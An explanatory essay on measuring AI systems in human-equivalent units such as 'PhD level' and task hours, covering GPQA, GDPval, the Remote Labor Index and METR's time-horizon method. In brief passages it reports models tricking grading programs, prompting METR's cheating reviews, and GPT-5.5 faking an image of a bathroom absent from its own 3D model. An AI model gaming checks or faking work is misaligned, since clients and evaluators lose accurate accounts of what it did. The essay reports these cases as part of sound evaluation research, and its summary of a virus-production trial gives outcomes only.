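# Measuring AI capability in human expert equivalents, and where the units fail

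## What does it mean to measure an AI system in human terms?

A human-equivalent unit measures an AI system's ability by comparing it with what people can do. Examples include "PhD level" and "a week of human work". AI companies, independent evaluators, forecasters and journalists use such units largely because most readers have some idea of what a graduate student or a working week is, but no idea what a score of 71% on a specialist test means. Three statements from recent years show that people who use these units are making quite different claims, even though the units look interchangeable in a headline.

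In 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had divided AI progress into five internal levels and thought it was near the second, at which a system can do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate but no access to tools. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now had an "automated research intern". In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, according to METR's update, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

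"PhD level" compares the system to a kind of person without specifying which tasks it can do or how long they are. "A work week" describes how long the tasks would take a person, and the model may finish them in far less time. "Research intern" also sounds like a kind of person, but OpenAI defines it by the work, as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require the system to learn on the job as a junior colleague would. The phrase "under human direction" matters because OpenAI found that, over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

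### Why a percentage is not enough

The usual way to test an AI system is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that yields a score, most often the percentage solved. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what such scores mean in the real world. One reason, given by Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) in *BRIDGE*, is that a score can rise because models do better on short, routine tasks while the long ones stay out of reach. For example, on a benchmark of eighty ten-minute tasks and twenty day-long ones, a model could climb from 60% to 80% without completing any of the day-long tasks.

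Percentage scores also can't show much further progress once a system nears 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model of that name was released in September 2026, reported scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. A successor can gain at most two points on the first and none on the second, however much better it is. Researchers then write a harder test, but 30% on the new test can't be compared with 98% on the old one. This makes forecasting nearly impossible. The essay *interpreting the metr time horizons post* argues that no one can predict the benchmark scores of AI systems many years ahead, because the benchmarks that would challenge those systems don't exist yet.

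Measuring tasks by how long they take humans is appealing because it puts a five-minute task and a month-long one on the same scale, and the scale has no upper limit. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, calls it the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Forecasts in human time can also be checked as new models are tested. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take humans about 24 hours. By early March a model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative.

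Although the unit has no ceiling, the set of tasks still limits how much capability can be measured. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had solved so many of the tasks that few were left to distinguish it from a stronger model.

### Four families of unit

Credential labels describe a system by human rank or schooling. OpenAI's levels, as Bloomberg reported them, ran from conversation through doctorate-level reasoning, agents that act on a user's behalf, and systems that come up with innovations, to AI that can do the work of an organisation. Such a label is usually based on how a system answered a set of questions, and its other abilities are inferred from the way abilities cluster in people. A person with a doctorate can almost always also follow a long correspondence and notice when an instrument is broken, so the degree is good evidence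 of abilities that were never examined. An AI system may pass the same examination without having those abilities. The human world also gives little reason to expect AI to reach OpenAI's levels in order, since plenty of people work independently for days without reasoning at doctorate level, and a bus company can run well without innovators or PhDs.

A score against a human baseline is a more modest measure. Evaluators give the same tasks to an AI system and to a stated group of people, then compare the results. METR's November update included a test of this kind, in which models scored philosophical arguments. They fell short of human performance, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A looser version compares the AI system's work with an employer's expectations instead of a measured group. In *We tried to automate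 Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) took tasks that staff of the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the models' work by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two best models averaged 65%. Evaluators directly observe the marks for particular pieces of work, but they have to infer that the tasks represent the job and, where there is a baseline, that the people in it represent the profession.

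Comparing AI systems with a human standard can still add information that ranking them against each other does not. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round in which none of six models met Epoch's employee standard. Two of the six lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general ability that Epoch fits to many benchmarks and does not tie to human time. Their lead on that index does not show how far they are from the level of an adequate employee.

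The use of human time as a unit, as in the "work week", owes much to Ngo (2023), *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Ngo wanted to stop treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds, as a single threshold. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has only time t per task. The time limit applies only to the experts. A one-second AGI recognises objects and ungrammatical sentences as well as experts do at a glance. A one-hour AGI handles problem sets and most white-collar tasks, such as giving a legal opinion. A one-month AGI can found a startup or make a scientific discovery. A one-year AGI can do basically everything, since people can nearly always break longer projects into parts. Ngo chose experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks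 that beating "most humans" at chess or programming is barely a defined achievement.

In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute ones. When a reader asked how soon AI would work coherently over several days, he guessed that t might grow tenfold every year and a half, which would put that six or seven years away. Another reader objected that month-long tasks are not all alike. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new type of lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, might each take a person a month, but this reader expected AI to do the first soon and language models never to do the second. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but thought it would master them closer together than one would expect without the framework. Much of the value of human time as a unit depends on whether this empirical prediction is right.

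METR's version is narrower. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR observes how long skilled people take and which tasks the model solves, then infers the horizon from a curve fitted to those results. The model need only succeed half the time on tasks drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whereas Ngo's definition requires a system to beat most experts across most cognitive work. An eight-hour horizon is therefore a much weaker claim than an eight-hour AGI, and METR warns that it does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The human side of the "work week" statement is also partly inferred, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal notes.

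Researcher-equivalents and research speed-ups describe the output of a whole laboratory rather than single tasks, and they require the most inference. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" of eight hours each for every workday of human labour. This figure counts running time, so it would rise just as fast if the agents ran experiments nobody needed. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly cautions that the figure does not show how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind such counts, because the steps hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

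A speed-up is even harder to observe, because it compares a laboratory's actual pace of research with the pace it would have kept without AI help, which can't be measured directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most prominent attempt. Newsroom America summarized its result as AI possibly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, and METR says that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

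### Better, better by as much, twice as good

Which calculations are meaningful for a unit depends on its type of scale. School exam marks, used as a measure of mathematical ability, are ordinal, meaning they only rank pupils. A pupil with 60 marks is probably better at mathematics than one with 40, but the marks don't measure how much better. If the examiner had set more easy questions, the same two pupils might have scored 75 and 70, which would keep their order but change the gap and the ratio between their marks.

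Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal amounts everywhere. Going from 10 to 20 °C is the same warming as going from 20 to 30 °C. In Fahrenheit those temperatures are 50, 68 and 86, so the two steps are still equal, but 68 is not twice 50. An interval scale therefore supports the claim that something "improved by as much", but not the claim that 20 °C is "twice as hot" as 10 °C. "Twice" requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Running time is on a ratio scale, since 20 minutes for five kilometres is half of 40 minutes in both seconds and hours. More formally, a claim is safe if it stays true under every permitted relabelling of the scale. An ordinal scale permits any change that preserves order, an interval scale permits any change from x to ax + b with a positive, and a ratio scale permits only multiplication by a positive number, from x to ax.

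Fitted ability scores such as the ECI can be interval scales at best. The model that Liu and colleagues use, a close relative of Epoch's, gives the probability that a system solves a task as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the system's ability, b the task's difficulty, and a how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Add 10 to every θ and every b, and no prediction changes. Double them all and halve every a, and again nothing changes. The zero and the size of the unit are free choices, so a doubled score means nothing by itself. Liu and colleagues give their scale an outside meaning by matching it to tasks with known human times, and find that one step up in difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time.

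Hours, by contrast, have a true zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. But an AI system that can do the two-hour task isn't necessarily twice as capable. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) made that leap when it told readers that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The tasks' length in human time had doubled. Suppose four successive models have horizons of one, two, four and eight hours. Their progress accelerates when plotted in hours but is steady when plotted as the number of doublings (0, 1, 2, 3). Both plots use the same measurements, which can't settle which plot shows ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, even finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

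### From the score to the thing people care about

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the extent to which a number measures what people take it to measure. Judging it involves two inferences. The first is from a record of passes and failures to a real ability to do tasks of that sort. This inference can fail if a task is broken, the human time is badly estimated, or a model tricks the grading program, which is why METR has people review suspicious runs. The second is from that ability to what people care about, such as whether the system could do a programmer's job.

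Eighty words a minute is exactly twice as fast as forty, and a short typing test measures the difference well. An employer who wants a good secretary may reasonably prefer the faster typist, but would be foolish to pay double for speed alone. Typing speed can help rank candidates even if it is only loosely related to the job, but twice the speed means twice the value only if the value of the work rises in strict proportion to speed.

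For AI systems, the second step is less reliable than the first. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to the test. METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. In follow-up work, METR found that performance dropped substantially when it assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a job its own researchers do and one where the results are harder to check. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful.

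## What does it show when a model matches or beats experts?

The best-known evidence behind the label "PhD level" is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), an exam that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and are hard enough that a web search would not give away the answers. Two groups answered them to provide human baselines. The experts had or were working towards a doctorate in the question's field. The non-experts were just as highly educated but in other fields, so a physicist might have to answer a question on organic chemistry. They could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. The experts got 65% right and the non-experts 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

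That 65% comes from experts who each answered questions from only one field, whereas a model answers questions from all of them. A chemist who got 65% in chemistry and 34% in each of the other two subjects would average about 44% on an exam split equally among the three. A model that scored 50% would therefore fall below the 65% PhD score but still beat a typical PhD who took the whole exam.

Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that Rein and colleagues selected largely because the experts had answered them correctly and most non-experts had not. At least three different expert scores for it are in circulation. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists 65% beside the Diamond results, although that figure is for the larger collection. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses 81.2%, the original experts' score on the Diamond questions.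 That score is inflated because their correct answers helped decide which questions stayed in. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* announced a new comparison in 2024, for which the company recruited its own experts with PhDs. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report excerpted in Human Progress' *In Awe Scientists Impressed by Latest ChatGPT Model o1*.

| Who answered | Questions | Correct |
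|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with web access | larger collection | 34% |
| Experts in their own field | larger collection | 65% |
| OpenAI's PhD recruits | Diamond | just under 70% |
| OpenAI's o1 (2024) | Diamond | 78% |
| Original experts | Diamond | 81.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 (late 2024) | Diamond | 87.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Diamond | 96.3% |

Which model first beat human experts on this benchmark depends on the baseline. OpenAI presented o1 as the first, which is true when the baseline is the score of the experts OpenAI recruited. But o1 fell short of the 81.2% baseline, and Stanford HAI names o3 as the first model to pass. Current models exceed every version of the baseline, so the dispute no longer matters for them. GPT-6 Astra gets about seven of the 198 questions wrong. On 1 September, the top three models were within a percentage point of one another on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*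 (2026), a leaderboard that the evaluation firm has now archived.

### Why the same score means less for a model

OpenAI warned that its result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect. Calling the model "PhD-level" leaves out that warning. Claus Wilke, in a passage quoted by the data visualisation site FlowingData, objects to the label itself. He argues that a doctorate takes tenacity rather than exceptional intelligence, and that a model has tenacity for as long as somebody pays for the computing. He thinks models lack the ability to really reason, to examine their own thinking, to build and revise an accurate picture of a research topic, and to cope with facts that few people have met or written about.

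Wilke's claim that models cannot reason is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath. But Wilke is right about what a doctorate involves. A doctoral student spends years on a question that nobody has answered, whereas whoever wrote a GPQA question already knew the answer.

An exam pass, like a doctorate, is better evidence about a person's other abilities than about a model's, because the link between exams and jobs rests on experience with human candidates. Researchers have to measure that link again for models. In the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that a model that passes the bar exam may still be unable to advise a nervous client, and conclude that for AI such a test measures only performance on the test. That conclusion is too strong, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise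 together, which makes a combined index like the ECI possible. An exam score may well predict something about a model's other work.

Models have done much worse relative to experts on tests closer to research than on GPQA. The science chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives results for PaperArena, which it counts among end-to-end scientific research tasks. The best agent, meaning a model that can use tools and act over many steps, scored 38.8%, 45 points below the 83.5% scored by PhD experts. The same report puts models at 93% on GPQA Diamond, 12 points above experts. Newer agents may have closed much of the gap on PaperArena, but nobody could have predicted its size from the GPQA score.

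A low exam score can mislead just as easily. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, who discarded any question that the leading models of the day could answer. That selection more or less guaranteed a low score at first, and the o1 model got 8% when the exam came out in early 2025. Within about a year the best score was 38.3%. The paper introducing the exam says that even high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

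### From biology exams to the laboratory bench

By the spring of 2025, models were already beating experts on biology exams. One of these was the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues wrote to cover practical problems in virus laboratories. They gave expert virologists questions that suited their specialities and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

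*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tool that outscores virologists on laboratory problems also helps beginners do laboratory work. The randomized trial had 153 participants with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Seventy-seven could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The other 76 could use only the web, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were trained only in safety and the general use of AI models. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included things they did not need. The staff who judged the samples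 did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was the share of people who completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

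People who knew the field had expected a much larger effect, with AI more than doubling the success rate. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that AI would raise completion of the core tasks from 18.8% to 40.4%. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted a rise from 12% to 27%.

Several things limited how much the models helped. Exam questions are already written in technical language, whereas a novice has to know what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if part of the skill is learned by watching someone handle a flask without contaminating it.

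The trial shows that a model's two-to-one lead over virologists on an exam is not a reliable estimate of how much it helps in practice, but it does not show that AI is useless in a laboratory. So few participants finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. All the participants were novices, so the result does not carry over to trained biologists, who can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. The newest models they used date from August 2025 and became available only near the end of the trial. The trial also did not test what a model could do if it directed the work itself.

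### Handing over the work itself

Samples of real work are a natural alternative to exams. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including film editors, social workers and estate agents. They were chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, as the occupations in each sector that earn the most in total and that people do mainly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a request, any files it required and a finished product. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

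For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation ranked the products without being told who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's version, but people usually quote a figure that also includes ties. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, so the result depends a good deal on taste.

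In the first round, in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. By February 2026 the top figure was 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Scores for later models mostly come from a version run by Artificial Analysis, which rates models with Elo, the system chess uses to rank players by wins and losses. As Brand and Burnham point out, that version compares models only with one another, not with human work, so its scores cannot be used to update the 74%.

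A model that matches professionals with a 50% win rate could have an even chance on every task, or it could win all of one half of the tasks and lose all of the other. An employer would treat those cases very differently. The win rate also counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, the experts rated about 29% of its products on those tasks as unfit for use, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. If those shares held for a model that lost half its comparisons, about one in seven of all its products would be unusable and one in 67 catastrophic. The experts did not rate the professionals' losing products in the same way, so there is no human figure for comparison.

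Somebody also has to find the bad products. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time a professional needs when they try the model once, check the result and redo the job themselves if it is not good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Professionals working alone needed 404 minutes on average, and checking the model's work took 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the professional, so it took under five minutes. But its win rate was 39%, and with time added for checking its work and redoing the tasks it lost, the average comes to about 360 minutes, a speed-up of only 1.12 times. For the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, checking and redoing took longer than doing the job by hand. On GPT-5's timings, a win rate of 50% would give a speed-up of about 1.28 times. The estimate is rough, since people get quicker at checking with practice, and it doesn't account for catastrophic mistakes.

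The tasks are also better defined than most jobs. Each request contains all the information needed, and the model gets one attempt, with no chance to ask questions or respond to feedback. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context, something new employees spend much of their first few months doing.

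### Work that a client would accept

Models look much less capable on the Remote Labor Index, which also compares their work with that of professionals. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done for pay. They include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, product designs and musical arrangements. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less. Human evaluators compare the AI system's product with the freelancer's and decide whether it meets the brief at least as well, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

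At first the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July 2026 that the figure had risen to 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a top score of 15.8%, from Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 passed on 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Both companies have since released stronger models.

Calling a model "as good as a professional" says little without specifying the tasks, as GPT-5.2's results show. It matched or beat the professional in 71% of GDPval comparisons at a high-effort setting, but in only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. The standards are similar, since in both cases people judge the model's work against a paid human's, but the work is very different. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of work that someone has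 to look at or listen to, which has been harder for models. Brand and Burnham add that early versions of that test probably understated the models' abilities because they had a one-hour limit and little suitable software installed.

The later set-up is far more generous, giving a model up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises its work before it submits. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must come from better tools rather than better models. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount, because it costs more to run. Even so, the Center for AI Safety says a client would have rejected all three Fable 5 products it shows as examples. In one of those projects, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its own 3D model did not contain.

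The pass rates depend heavily on whether the judges are human. The Center also built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on older models. Its pass rate for GPT-5.5 was then 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human judges, and its pass rate for Opus 4.8 was 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it greatly overstated how much of their work was acceptable, which is what a human-equivalent unit is supposed to measure.

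### Two hours or thirty-two

Even with the same experts and tasks, the result can change with the time allowed. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, gave AI agents and human specialists the same open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as the human experts when both had two hours, but that the humans scored twice as high when both had 32 hours.

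Both results are fair comparisons. A person needs time to read unfamiliar code and form a plan, and may have achieved little after two hours. The agents of 2024 found quick improvements and then gained much less from the extra hours. At some budget between two and 32 hours, people and agents performed equally well, and "expert level" would have described the agents without further explanation only at that budget. A company that wanted fast fixes and one that wanted a week of sustained research could reasonably have made opposite decisions based on the same study.

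Agents have since become better at using long stretches of time. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents that keep their plans, code and results in shared files, so that later steps can build on earlier ones. On one task, detecting insults in text, the team ran 74 rounds of experiments in 23 hours without human help. It improved its best result 18 times and raised its score from 0.903 to 0.982, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that agents can keep improving their work well past the two-hour mark. It doesn't show whether agents or humans would win RE-Bench today, because it was a single run and no human worked on the same task for 23 hours.

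In two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents produced whole research papers. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. People stepped in only for practical matters such as supplying passwords and fixing a software bug. Human experts who read the papers called one dense and heavily hedged, objected that its training data were small and poorly justified, and said the other treated examples as proof. The agents had found similar faults in their own final reviews, including a 40-line block of hedging aimed at imaginary reviewers. More hours would not obviously have helped, because the agents had finished every step and the weakness was in their judgement of what made a good paper.

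### Measuring against everybody

All these comparisons depend on a small group of people, whether virologists, freelancers or the PhDs whom OpenAI happened to recruit. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the whole world's population instead. They rate the difficulty of a question by the share of people, p, who would get it right:

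L = −log_B(p)

The number of people who can answer a question shrinks by a factor of B from one level to the next. If B is 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, and only one in a thousand can answer a level 3 question. An evaluator could then say that a system handles reasoning problems that only one person in a thousand can solve, instead of calling it "human level". Romero and colleagues build such scales for 18 separate abilities and kinds of knowledge, because a system may be far above most people in one and below them in another.

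Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers have to estimate p. They start with published tests that report how many people got each question right, including PISA, the international assessment of 15-year-olds. They give a language model each question, its success rate and a description of the test-takers. The model estimates how the world's population would do, allowing for age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

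Critics of human comparison say that the samples are biased, often towards educated people in rich Western countries. Romero and colleagues agree, but would correct the samples rather than give up on human reference points. They think the older criticism of intelligence testing applies mostly to ranking people by a single number, which they do not do. Critics also object that AI systems find different things difficult. The researchers reply that people and AI systems tend to fail on the same questions, provided difficulty is measured well. They deny that measuring people on a scale made from people is circular, since the average human foot can serve as a unit of length for measuring both particular feet and other objects.

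The example of the foot answers the charge of circularity well, but it doesn't address the harder problem of construct validity. A foot rule can measure a table because a table has length in exactly the sense that a foot does. No choice of unit can settle whether an AI system's answers reflect "reasoning" in the sense that a schoolchild's do.

The estimates are more accurate for some tests than for others. To check them, the researchers had language models predict the results of everyone who took a test from the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants. The average errors were 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, but 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. On TIMSS, the correlation between predicted and actual results was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated with the full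 results at about 0.83, so by that measure the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse.

Small errors also matter far more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. An error of three percentage points hardly changes the level of a question that half the population can answer. But if the true share is one in a thousand, the same error turns 0.1% into 3.1% and lowers the question from level 3 to about level 1.5. All comparisons with experts are at the top of the scale, but most of the human data come from tests written for schoolchildren and the general public.

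## How is a model given a length in human hours?

METR finds people who can do a piece of expert work and times them. This avoids estimating what share of the world's population could do the work, which is hard. METR then uses those times and an AI system's results on the same tasks to calculate the system's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The same results give an 80% horizon, where it would succeed four times out of five.

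### Choosing tasks and timing people

METR has documented the 228 tasks in its Time Horizon 1.1 set in particular detail. They come from three collections. The 66 in SWAA are single steps of software work that take a person seconds. The 157 in HCAST cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person from minutes to more than 20 hours. The other five are machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench.

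Three tasks from the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues show the range of lengths. One of the shortest, at about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script (a small file of commands) from four file names. A task of just under an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, using rules worked out from example files. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast by moving its calculations to a graphics processor, while keeping all its functions.

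METR counts something as a long task only if it cannot easily be split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at once. Debugging a complicated system is a better example, since each repair may expose a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

To find the human time, METR pays skilled professionals, called baseliners, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n values. If one baseliner needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

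In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, estimated that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer. He also explained that METR leaves out failed attempts because baseliners often fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Counting a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five hours would lengthen the human times too. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

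### Running the model and fitting a curve

To attempt these tasks, a language model needs software called a scaffold, which gives it tools and passes back the result of each action. METR first tries the model on a small separate set of tasks, to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on every task in the suite, usually six to eight times, and marks each run as a pass or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

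The scaffold can affect the result. When METR (2026) moved its tests to new software in January, it ran five models on the original tasks in both set-ups. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while the estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Some of the difference was chance, and all the changes were well within METR's margins of error.

METR now has a success rate for each task and a human time to go with it. It fits a curve to them in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

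log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in hours, and p is the probability that the model succeeds on a task of that length. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds. The number a is the log-odds for a one-hour task, because log₂(1) is zero. The number b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length, so a large b means a steep curve.

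For each model, METR chooses the a and b that make that model's record of passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, since a model that can do one of them can probably do the rest. The suite has about 80 families of similar tasks, and each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a task on its own, rather than 16 times.

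The 50% horizon is the task length at which success and failure are equally likely. The odds are then 1 and their natural logarithm is zero, so log₂(t) = a/b and the horizon is 2^(a/b) hours. For the 80% horizon, the odds are 4, whose natural logarithm is about 1.39, so log₂(t) = (a − 1.39)/b.

Using log₂(t) assumes that going from one minute to two lowers the log-odds by as much as going from ten hours to 20. The uneven steps that Fithian found, mainly between two and 30 minutes, count against this assumption.

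### A 14-hour model

METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.05 hours. These two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve. The log-odds fall by 1.39 between 1.05 and 14.5 hours, which is 3.79 doublings, so b is 1.39/3.79, or about 0.37. Since 14.5 hours is 3.86 doublings of one hour, a is about 1.41. The curve then gives a success rate for a task of any length:

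| Human time | Log-odds | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.41 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 0.31 | 58% |
| 14.5 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 40 hours | −0.54 | 37% |

A "14-hour" model therefore fails about a fifth of one-hour tasks. It should also complete more than a third of tasks that take a person a full working week, but this is an extrapolation, because the suite has no task longer than 30 hours.

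Neither fact can be worked out from the 50% horizon alone. A second model could have the same horizon of 14.5 hours but a much steeper curve, with b equal to 1, so that it would succeed on 98% of one-hour tasks and only 19% of 40-hour ones. An employer with many small jobs would much prefer the second model, but someone willing to try a very long job several times might prefer the first.

Like a 50% win rate on GDPval, a 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third and failed every time on around another third. Its results were mixed on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again helps.

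METR soon revised the Opus 4.6 estimates because its fitting program had wrongly penalised steep curves. This had made every curve a little too flat, as METR explained in a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions. For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the error had overstated recent models' chances of success on long tasks and lengthened their 50% horizons. The corrected horizons for Opus 4.6 were 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. Its predicted success rates for tasks of one, eight and 40 hours became 81%, 56% and 33%.

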